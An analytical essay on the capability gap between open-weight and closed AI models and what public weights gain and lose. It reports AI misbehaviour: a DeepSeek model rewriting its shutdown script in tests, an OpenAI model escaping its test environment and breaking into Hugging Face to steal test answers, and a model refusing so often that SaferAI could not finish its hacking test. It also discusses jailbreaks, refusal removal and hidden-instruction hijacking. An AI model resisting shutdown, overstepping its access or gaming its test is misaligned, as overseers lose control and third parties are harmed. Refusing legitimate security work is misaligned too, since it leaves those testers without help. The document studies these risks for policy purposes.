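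"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on chip speed. Cornelißen equates this with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to do the amount of computing that Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5 required, not counting time for experiments or serving customers. Moonshot could rent less than the threshold at each of several sites, but the rule counts data centres together if they pool their resources over a network. Moonshot could use separate sites to answer users' questions much more easily than to train one large model.

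*Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot's K4 would be significantly larger than K3 and that the company wanted more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. In the week of the new rule, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

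The Business Times, citing people familiar with Moonshot, reports that the company's usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Cornelißen notes that K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027. The open field's lag grows by a day for each day between releases, so doubling the interval would add three months to the average lag, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as the last. Other developers would probably release open models in the meantime, and Moonshot itself released K3.1 Pro little more than three months after K3.

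These delays are still forecasts, and the supply may not stop completely. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal for 32 servers in China containing banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover about 256 chips, too few to replace large overseas clusters. Shortages also push developers to use their computing power more efficiently. Six months after the May 2025 version of R1, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored four points higher on Epoch's index with almost the same computing power.

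US chip export controls also affect Chinese companies' closed models. They widen the gap because Chinese laboratories currently lead in open models, and they would widen it less if an American company took over that lead. The US government can tighten or relax the controls, but they would be a poorly targeted safety measure because a chip shortage delays a harmless translation model as readily as a dangerous model.

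### Why companies open or close their weights

A strong model narrows the gap only if its developer releases the weights. Meta led open releases with its Llama series, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open model released twelve days later, scored just under 152, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best closed model on the list, scored nearly 158. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap would have been under three points instead of six. Meta's decision plausibly mattered as much as months of technical progress, though each score is uncertain by several points.

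Withholding a model makes less difference when a similar one is already open. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but kept some of the larger ones closed. One of the closed models, Qwen3-Max, scored 145 in September 2025, slightly below an open Qwen model from July.

There was a safety argument for Meta's decision as well as any commercial one. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes the finding that a Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The commercial argument is that once weights are public, other firms can host the model without bearing its training cost, and competition between them drives down the price. By August 2026 one such host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had handled in late March, by Cloutier and colleagues' count. A developer gives up more potential revenue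 by publishing a frontier model than an older one, so an open developer's incentive to withhold its weights grows as it catches up.

Companies that earn their money from something other than selling access to models have reasons to publish model weights. Amazon charges customers for the computing they use to run Ergo in its cloud, whether or not the weights are free. Nvidia sells chips to whoever trains or hosts a model. Its industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights lower costs and protect customers from dependence on a single provider. For a newer laboratory, free weights are also a cheap way to win users abroad. These motives can change quickly, and so can official policy. The think tank CNAS interprets draft Chinese export controls as a possible turn away from open weights.

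Public and philanthropic money could make open releases depend less on such calculations. Most national projects so far have adapted existing models to their own languages. Consensus Drift counts six built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. This work can help speakers of those languages, but it depends on some company continuing to publish a good base model, and it does not raise the general ability of the best open model. To do that, a government or foundation would have to fund a very large training run, or pay a company enough to publish weights it would otherwise sell access to.

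### When the frontier slows or goes out of sight

Open models can also catch up because the leading models stop becoming more capable. After GPT-4, OpenAI concentrated on making the model cheaper and faster. Cloutier and colleagues attribute much of the catch-up in 2024 to this focus.

Suppose open and closed models both gain 14 points a year, with open models eight points behind, and every leading laboratory pauses for three months. Open models gain 3.5 points during the pause, so the gap falls to 4.5. The lag stays at about seven months at first, because the pause doesn't change when closed models reached the level open models are at now. It falls to about four months only when open models pass the level at which the leaders paused.

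This assumes that open developers continue at full speed. If they depend on copying the leaders' ideas or distilling their models, a pause will eventually slow them too. Stronger closed models can therefore help open ones catch up, and recent releases are consistent with this. Anthropic and OpenAI together released a model every 213 days on average in the first era and every 51 days in the current one, yet Cloutier and colleagues found that open models caught up faster in the current era.

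Withholding a finished model, unlike not building it, increases the distance between open models and the best existing model. The published gap stops growing, however, because the usual measurements count only models that the public can use. Withholding the model also slows followers, since outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, while its developer can still use it for research. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility that leaders will use capable models to improve chips and algorithms, which would add to their advantage before anyone outside could measure it.

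### Raising open models or holding back closed ones

A gap that would have been eight points can end up at four because open models gain four more points or because closed models gain four fewer. A chart of the gap would look the same either way. In the first case, anyone can download a more capable model, including any dangerous abilities it has. In the second, open models are no more dangerous than they would have been, and new abilities take longer to appear anywhere.

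Cheaper training, distillation, better access to chips, public funding and decisions to publish all narrow the gap by making open models more capable. This brings the benefits people want from a smaller gap, but each release needs checking against the safety limit. A slowdown by the leading laboratories narrows the gap without requiring such checks on open models, but it gives users of open models nothing new and delays the benefits of better closed ones. It also shortens the head start defenders get from using stronger closed models before comparable open ones arrive.

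Chip controls and barriers to distillation widen the gap by holding open models back. They can delay dangerous abilities, but they delay safe ones too. Keeping strong models internal narrows the public gap, but it is the least informative way to do so, because the dangerous ability already exists and someone could steal the weights. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try.

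## What a smaller gap brings

Some of the claimed benefits of open models require only a good enough model, while others require one close to the best closed model. We can tell them apart by asking what users would lose if open models arrived three, six or twelve months behind their closed equivalents.

### Price and competition

Open models cost far less than closed ones of similar measured ability. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found a price difference of 87 to 90% on OpenRouter. Competition between hosting firms explains much of it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) counted sixteen firms serving DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft served GPT-5. The discount seems to shrink near the frontier. In September 2026, by Mozilla's comparison, the best open model scored three points below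 the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index at 60% of the price, and two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much buyers could save by switching to open models. They looked at all use of closed models on OpenRouter from June to August 2025, which they put at about 1% of the market. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark, and assumed all the closed model's use moved to it. Spending would have fallen by 57 to 80%, depending on how they chose the replacement. Applying the median, 71%, to an estimated market of $35.1 billion gave potential savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

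This estimate is probably too high. It relies on public benchmarks, on which open models do best, and assumes that switching costs nothing. Many of the replaced models were not at the frontier. One was GPT-4.1, which Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat on two tests at about a tenth of the price. Buyers could have made some of the same savings by moving to newer, cheaper closed models.

Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models vanished, their users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. This assumes each user would move to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The estimate is probably too low, because it also assumes closed developers would not raise their prices without competition from open models.

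The size of the benefit depends on whether open models hold closed prices down, and the evidence is mixed. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek launched V2 at $0.14 per million tokens. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o that same month at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so the timing does not show which company set off the change. Du also finds that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years. DeepSeek reached 13%, which accounts for less than half of that loss.

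Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that closed developers rarely change a model's price after launch. Prices barely moved even in the eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1, which cost 96% less than OpenAI's o1. The price of a given level of ability still falls by about 71% a year, because new models offer more for the money. Open models may therefore influence what closed developers charge for their next model, but nobody has isolated that effect.

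The cost of a longer lag is easier to estimate for an individual buyer. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for a new closed capability and could get it for $13 a month once an open model catches up. A three-month lag costs the company about $260, a six-month lag about $520 and a twelve-month lag about $1,040. These are maximums, since a cheaper closed model might arrive before the open one.

A smaller gap would not be enough to make buyers switch. Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores. They suggest the reasons may include the cost of adapting existing systems, the legal protection an established supplier offers, and ignorance of the alternatives. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models, 27% named computing costs and 26% named security, privacy or compliance, while only 17% said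 the models were not good enough.

### What a few months are worth to buyers

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much closeness to the frontier matters. They followed the models sold on OpenRouter week by week from February 2024 to October 2026 and estimated how buyers weigh ability against price. In their model, an advantage of one standard deviation in ability multiplies a model's share of use by *e*^2.74, or about fifteen. The frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year. A model that is *t* years behind and costs the same as a frontier model therefore attracts this fraction of the frontier model's use:

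*e*^(−2.74 × 1.03 × *t*)

That comes to about half at three months, a quarter at six and 6% at twelve.

A lower price makes up for part of the lag. On Zhang and colleagues' main estimate of price sensitivity, a model that costs 87% less gets about four times as much use, which offsets roughly six months of lag. They think this estimate may be too low, and the higher values they consider would increase the offset to a year or more. At the 70% discount Mozilla found relative to Fable 5, the offset is three and a half months on the main estimate.

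Individual uses differ widely from the average. In programming, a frontier model loses half its share of use about every nine weeks as newer models appear. In role-play this takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline. An ageing frontier model is in much the same position as a new open model that is equally far behind, so these rates give a rough idea of how much a lag reduces a model's use in each field.

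The last row of the table below measures ability directly, using Mozilla's analysis of tests by the research group METR. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. For closed models, this length has doubled about every 5.5 months.

| | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
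| Use compared with a frontier model at the same price, all fields | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| Programming | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| Role-play | 73% | 54% | 29% |
| Translation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Length of task, if the frontier model manages 12 hours | 8.2 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.6 hours |

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so companies with settled systems would probably react less sharply than the first four rows suggest.

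The common objection that most work does not need a frontier model is largely right. Demirer and colleagues ranked use by the ability of the model and found that in December 2025 even the 90th percentile was well below the best model available. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that closed developers keep their pricing power in critical work, while open models take the high-volume, cost-sensitive work. But programming makes up about half of OpenRouter use, and even a three-month gap matters for programming.

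### What bond markets expected

Bond prices indirectly reflect the wider economy. In theory, investors who expect either great abundance or catastrophe have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) measured how US bond yields changed from fifteen trading days before to fifteen days after each of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025.

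Long-term government yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed model release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Corporate bond yields followed a similar pattern. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between open models near the frontier and those further behind, so investors do not seem to have been reacting to how close a model was to the frontier.

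This is hard to read as evidence of a benefit, because higher yields could mean that investors expected faster growth, a greater chance of disaster, or more borrowing by companies that want to run their own models. The sample is small, and in some of Björkegren's tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. Other news may also have coincided with the releases.

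Share prices are also hard to interpret. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), shares moved by almost the same amount around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, but the mix of companies affected was very different. Use of both open and closed models grew after R1, so the open model did not simply take customers from closed ones.

### Privacy and control of data

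A company that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone. With a closed model, it usually relies on the supplier's promise not to keep or misuse the data, which the AI Frontiers essay calls a "parchment guarantee". Some organisations have no choice because their country restricts foreign processing of critical workloads, as 47 countries do by Mozilla's count.

This benefit requires an open model that can do the job. A small and fairly old one may be enough to summarise patient records or sort letters, but a smaller gap matters when the private work is also difficult. A bank that cannot send its code outside has to rely on open models, so it is as far behind the frontier as they are. According to the table's last row, a bank six months behind could give its model tasks about half as long as those a competitor gives a closed model. Nobody has measured how much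 confidential work is that demanding.

Hardware is often the tighter limit. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running them requires at least eight Nvidia B300 chips. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. A better trillion-parameter model helps a clinic with one chip only if somebody distils it into a smaller model.

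Renting the model from a hosting firm avoids this limit. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Nagle compares these firms to Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux operating system. The customer again trusts another firm with its data, but it can choose a host in its own country and switch hosts without changing models.

### Independence from a few suppliers

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that three providers handle about 88% of the model use that American companies build into their products and systems. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan argues that an outage, price rise or policy change at one of them could affect all the businesses that depend on it. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which signed the July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights.

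Countries have less choice than companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud regions, only 30 of which have regions with the chips AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 of these chip-equipped regions, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without the chips to train a model can still download a small one and adapt it to its own language and laws on ordinary servers. Gomes cautions that this does not give a country the ability to train its own. Adapting a small model also does not require open models to be close to the proprietary frontier, since the models that fit on ordinary servers are well behind the best open ones.

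A government that normally rents a closed model can fall back on the best open model if its supplier cuts it off. Switching would be an inconvenience for most work if the open model were three months behind, but at twelve months the government could have to rebuild every system that relies on long, unsupervised tasks. The fallback would also become steadily less useful if new open releases stopped, because downloaded weights do not improve.

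The best open models come mostly from China, so relying on them usually means depending on Chinese developers. This dependence is milder than relying on a proprietary model, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. When DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in August 2026, customers could take the same weights to another host. But DeepSeek still decides whether to publish its next model and what to train it on, and a buyer may not notice political censorship or a hidden flaw. In December 2026, avoiding Chinese developers meant using Amazon's Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which added about three months to the lag. A second strong open developer in another country might do more for independence than shortening the lag by another month.

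### Concentrated power

The AI Frontiers essay calls dependence on AI rented from a few firms "digital feudalism". Unlike privacy, this concern depends directly on the size of the gap between open and leading models. A company whose AI is far better than anyone else's can outcompete its own customers, choose who gets access, and gain influence over governments that need it. An open model that is only good enough for translation does not prevent this.

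No study estimates how this kind of power changes with a lag of three, six or twelve months. The closest evidence is about market share. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at equal prices, a leader that is a year ahead wins nearly all the use that would otherwise be shared equally, while one that is three months ahead wins about two-thirds. The leader can spend the income on chips and staff for its next model. A lag of a few months may therefore limit a company's power considerably more than a lag of a year would, though market share is only a rough proxy for political influence.

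Even closing the gap completely would leave much of the problem in place. Someone with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies of an open model than someone with eight. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Closed developers can also keep their strongest models for themselves. In July 2026 Mozilla reported that open models accounted for about a third of use but 4% of revenue. That is good for users, but it does not give open developers the money to challenge the largest companies.

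### Research that needs the weights

Researchers who want to know why a model produced a piece of text usually need to see the numbers inside the model, which a closed model's interface doesn't show. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied how training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B that accompanied the malicious behaviour. Removing the pattern largely stopped the behaviour, even in copies trained on other harmful data.

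In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns for traits such as flattery and a tendency to invent facts. They used these patterns to detect when training was changing a model's character and to limit the change. Both experiments required reading and altering the model's internal activity, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow.

Both studies used models with 7 to 14 billion weights that were nine to twelve months old and had never been near the frontier, so a longer lag would hardly have affected the research. Small models are cheaper to experiment on, and other researchers can repeat the work. Some research on retraining does not need published weights. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20.

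A small gap matters for studying behaviour that appears only in very capable models, such as hiding a goal over a long task or recognising a test. Findings from a model with 14 billion weights may not apply to them. A three-month lag would do little harm, since a careful study often takes longer. With a twelve-month lag, outsiders would be studying models that the closed developers had already replaced several times. Nobody has measured how many important findings would come too late. Closed developers could reduce the harm by giving selected researchers access to their weights, but they would then choose who looks for problems.

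## What is lost when weights are public

Access to a model's weights lets researchers remove a malicious pattern from the model, but it also lets other people remove the model's refusals. Most other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to copies of the model that people run elsewhere.

### From a hosted service to a private copy

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for help with a weapon. The developer may have checked the customer's identity before opening the account. A filter can block the request. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because of its training, and if it answers, another filter can block the answer. Monitoring software looks for patterns across requests, which can expose someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Staff can then close the account. If the customer still finds a wording that works, the developer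 can block that wording for everyone or withdraw the model.

Developers use several layers because each one fails fairly often. If refusals fail on one dangerous request in ten, and the filters miss one in ten of the resulting answers, one request in a hundred succeeds. Real layers tend to fail on the same requests, so the benefit of combining them is smaller than this. But each failed attempt on a hosted model also risks getting the user's account suspended, whereas someone with a private copy can keep trying unobserved.

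| Safeguard | What remains after publication |
|---|---|
| Identity checks | Nothing, since anyone can download the weights |
| Trained refusals | They come with the weights, but users can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Only those that the user chooses to run |
| Monitoring | Nothing on private machines; hosting firms can monitor their own customers |
| Account bans | Nothing on private machines; a customer banned by one host can try another |
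| Patching | The developer can publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep working |

Some developers publish filters alongside their weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, these filters protect against accidents and unsophisticated attackers, and companies can build them into their own products. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools valuable but trivial to disable, so a published filter does not stop a determined criminal.

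Developers also lose control over who can use a model once they publish its weights. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security firms helped test the model during the delay and that Z.ai then released it under the MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and can keep that rule for as long as they like.

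Open weights can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They can do this in private, where the closed model's developer cannot detect it.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger a model's refusals conceal. They define the *safety gap* as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A model helps an attacker only if it knows the answer and is willing to give it, so they multiply two rates:

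effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by another AI model. The test set has 1,111 such requests, covering biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy and compliance separately because publishing dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be a risk.

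The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Most of the Llama models, as Meta released them, answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. With their safeguards removed, they answered up to 95%. Their accuracy hardly changed, so safety training had made the models refuse these requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

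Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest, or from roughly 40% to 80% after correcting for guessing, which would score 25%. At 95% compliance, effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards in place, it was below 0.05 for all but one Llama model. The safety gap therefore widened with size, and the Qwen models followed the same pattern. Testing only the released versions would have suggested that the larger models were hardly more dangerous than the smaller ones.

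These models date from 2024, and two families are too few to establish a general rule. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may overstate the danger. Some modified copies answered ordinary trivia questions noticeably worse than the originals, although others did almost as well.

### Evaluations of newer models

Tests of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 by CAISI, a US government body, show how much a newer open model's refusals depend on wording. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But it refused none of ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often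 than American ones.

CAISI tested the American models with their server-side filters on, as they are for ordinary customers. It was therefore comparing the protection around a closed service with the protection built into a set of weights. It did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also evaluated GLM-5.2. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 seems at odds with the refusals CAISI recorded, likely because SaferAI's tasks looked more like ordinary technical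 work than openly malicious requests. Opus 4.7's refusals can also hinder people who test their own systems for weaknesses, since they need help with much the same tasks.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, and none succeeded. Unlike a refusal, this safeguard protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it, so it is more likely to remain in place after the weights are published.

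Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested DeepSeek's August 2026 model with and without the provider's server-side safeguards. The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings.

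In one test, the model could edit a script meant to shut it down. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

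The 40% figure is a test result, not an estimate of how many downloaded copies would resist their owners. Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised this kind of test, and it may behave differently in real use. Concordia AI also found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. The difference between 40% and 12% is probably more reliable than either number, because the model could recognise the test in both conditions. The result matters to careful users as well as criminals, because a company that downloads the model to run unattended tasks and adds no guardrails of its own gets the version that interfered with shutdown more often.

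Jailbreaks that Concordia AI adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails also improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open models in all five areas, which limits what an attacker would gain from it.

Concordia AI tested the model through an interface, so its unguarded version still had its trained refusals. In its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek likewise promised to retest models without server-side filters before publishing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after retraining. By that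 standard, an open model crosses a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because tests of the released version understate what a modified copy can do.

### Why a flaw stays in existing copies

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have replaced those copies if someone had found a similar flaw.

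A developer who corrects a flaw in a model's weights must distribute a new file, and downloaded models have no built-in way to fetch it. The developer does not know who has copies and cannot reach the machines that hold them. Even a user who hears about the flaw may keep the old version because it works well enough, or because replacing it would mean repeating months of tests.

The problem is worse for adapted models. Suppose a company has retrained a flawed model to write medical notes. It cannot switch to the corrected weights without losing its own changes, so it has to either adapt the corrected model from the beginning or try to train the flaw out of its own version. Anyone who built on the company's version faces the same choice. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many developers in several countries, any of whom could introduce a harmful behaviour, which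 makes it hard to establish who is responsible.

If DeepSeek corrected the shutdown behaviour in its next release, existing copies of the August model would keep rewriting scripts as often as before. Users could still reduce the risk in those copies by adding filters or by keeping the shutdown program where the model cannot edit it, but only if they chose to.

Withdrawing a model slows its spread but does not reverse it. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from hosting sites a significant barrier for casual attackers, though determined ones can find copies elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can also make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. This should work well for ordinary users if the replacement is also better, but criminals who value the original model's flaw have no reason to switch.

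### The record of misuse

The best-documented harm involves image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) explains that offenders prefer these models because they run offline on a personal device, where there are few opportunities for moderation. The harm depends directly on the loss of a hosted service's filters and monitoring.

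For language models, most of the evidence shows that people could misuse them. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face deliberately trained to lack safeguards. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. These counts show that removing refusals is common, but they do not measure crime. Researchers use such models, and so do novelists and others tired of unnecessary refusals. Casper and colleagues also cite research that found versions adapted specifically for malicious tasks.

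In January 2026 researchers reported thousands of servers running open language models outside the security controls of the large AI platforms, including hundreds of instances with their guardrails removed. They warned that criminals could take over such servers to produce spam, phishing messages and disinformation (Vicens, Reuters, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*). By October the security company Symantec had documented attackers whose AI agent took over exposed AI models and used them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Poor server security made these attacks possible, so they are only partial evidence about the danger of publishing weights.

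There is still little evidence that open models have caused large-scale harm through cyberattacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls writing that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. He had argued that an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights would have accelerated existing cyber risks without causing a disaster. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities then came to light in October 2026. Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it.

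That wave of disclosures does not measure harm from open models, because defenders also search for vulnerabilities and Lambert does not trace the disclosures to any open model. He does describe an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site, and Lambert stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. But the experiment shows that a downloadable model can help with a serious part of an attack.

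The low number of known misuse cases is also weaker evidence that misuse is rare for open models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, while a model run on a private machine leaves no logs that outsiders can inspect. Investigators may recover malicious code without learning which model wrote it. We therefore cannot infer from the small number of reports that open models cause little harm, but we also cannot assume that much harm is going unseen.

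### What still limits misuse

People misuse closed models too, as defenders of open models point out. According to The Next Web, the safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of dangerous request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can block these jailbreaks once they know about them.

A closed model can also do serious damage before anyone intervenes. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its guardrails off when the model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it, and that OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Hugging Face used the open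 GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The incident shows that keeping weights private is not enough to make a model safe. Published weights are still harder to control, because no single company can switch off every copy, as OpenAI could with this model.

The cost of hardware also limits misuse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, and NVIDIA lists only its expensive Blackwell chips as supported hardware for DeepSeek's August model. Few criminals own such machines. But GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, has 320 billion weights, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2. At one byte per weight, its file would be 320 gigabytes, compared with 753 for GLM-5.2. The attackers in the Symantec case avoided the cost by using other people's machines.

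Renting is also cheap. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber study, a full attempt at the simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at list prices. But anyone who rents the model sends each request to a hosting firm, which can filter it, keep records and close the account. Hosting companies therefore still have some control over how large models are used after the weights are published.

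That control is weaker than a closed developer's because hosts do not have to apply the same rules. A customer banned by one of DeepSeek-V3's sixteen hosts could try the others. A customer can also rent chips and install the model on them, and the cloud company may then know who is paying but does not normally see the requests. Repositories such as Hugging Face can delete harmful versions, but thousands of models without safeguards are available there, which suggests that repositories leave most harmful versions up.

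Hosting firms are most likely to stop campaigns that need many machines for a long time, such as mass fraud or repeated attacks on company networks. They are much less likely to stop someone who needs a few good answers about a pathogen and can run a smaller model at home.

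## The lag as time for defenders to prepare

AISI calls the lag a *preparation time*, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards. For cyber capability, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, which on this view is how long defenders have to prepare.

The idea predates that study. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues noted that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as more developers can build them, and that such controls also block harmless uses. They urged more work on adapting society to the technology. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

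Toner argues that the frontier gets more expensive to reach while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore hope to keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but not to keep a fixed ability scarce, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

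She therefore rejects a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and strengthening safeguards. But she also criticises open-source advocates who stop at showing that such controls would fail, since the danger remains. She thinks a delay is worthwhile if people use it to prepare. She applies this argument only to misuse by people, because society has long experience of adapting to tools that criminals can abuse but none of dealing with machines more capable than itself.

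### How long a lag is long enough

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today and open models gain it after a lag of *L* months. Defenders start work today and need *D* months to build adequate protection. The period in which anyone can use the ability against inadequate defences is

exposure = max(0, *D* − *L*)

where max means the larger of the two values. If *D* is 8 and *L* is 5, the exposure lasts three months. The smallest safe lag is eight months, which is *D* itself.

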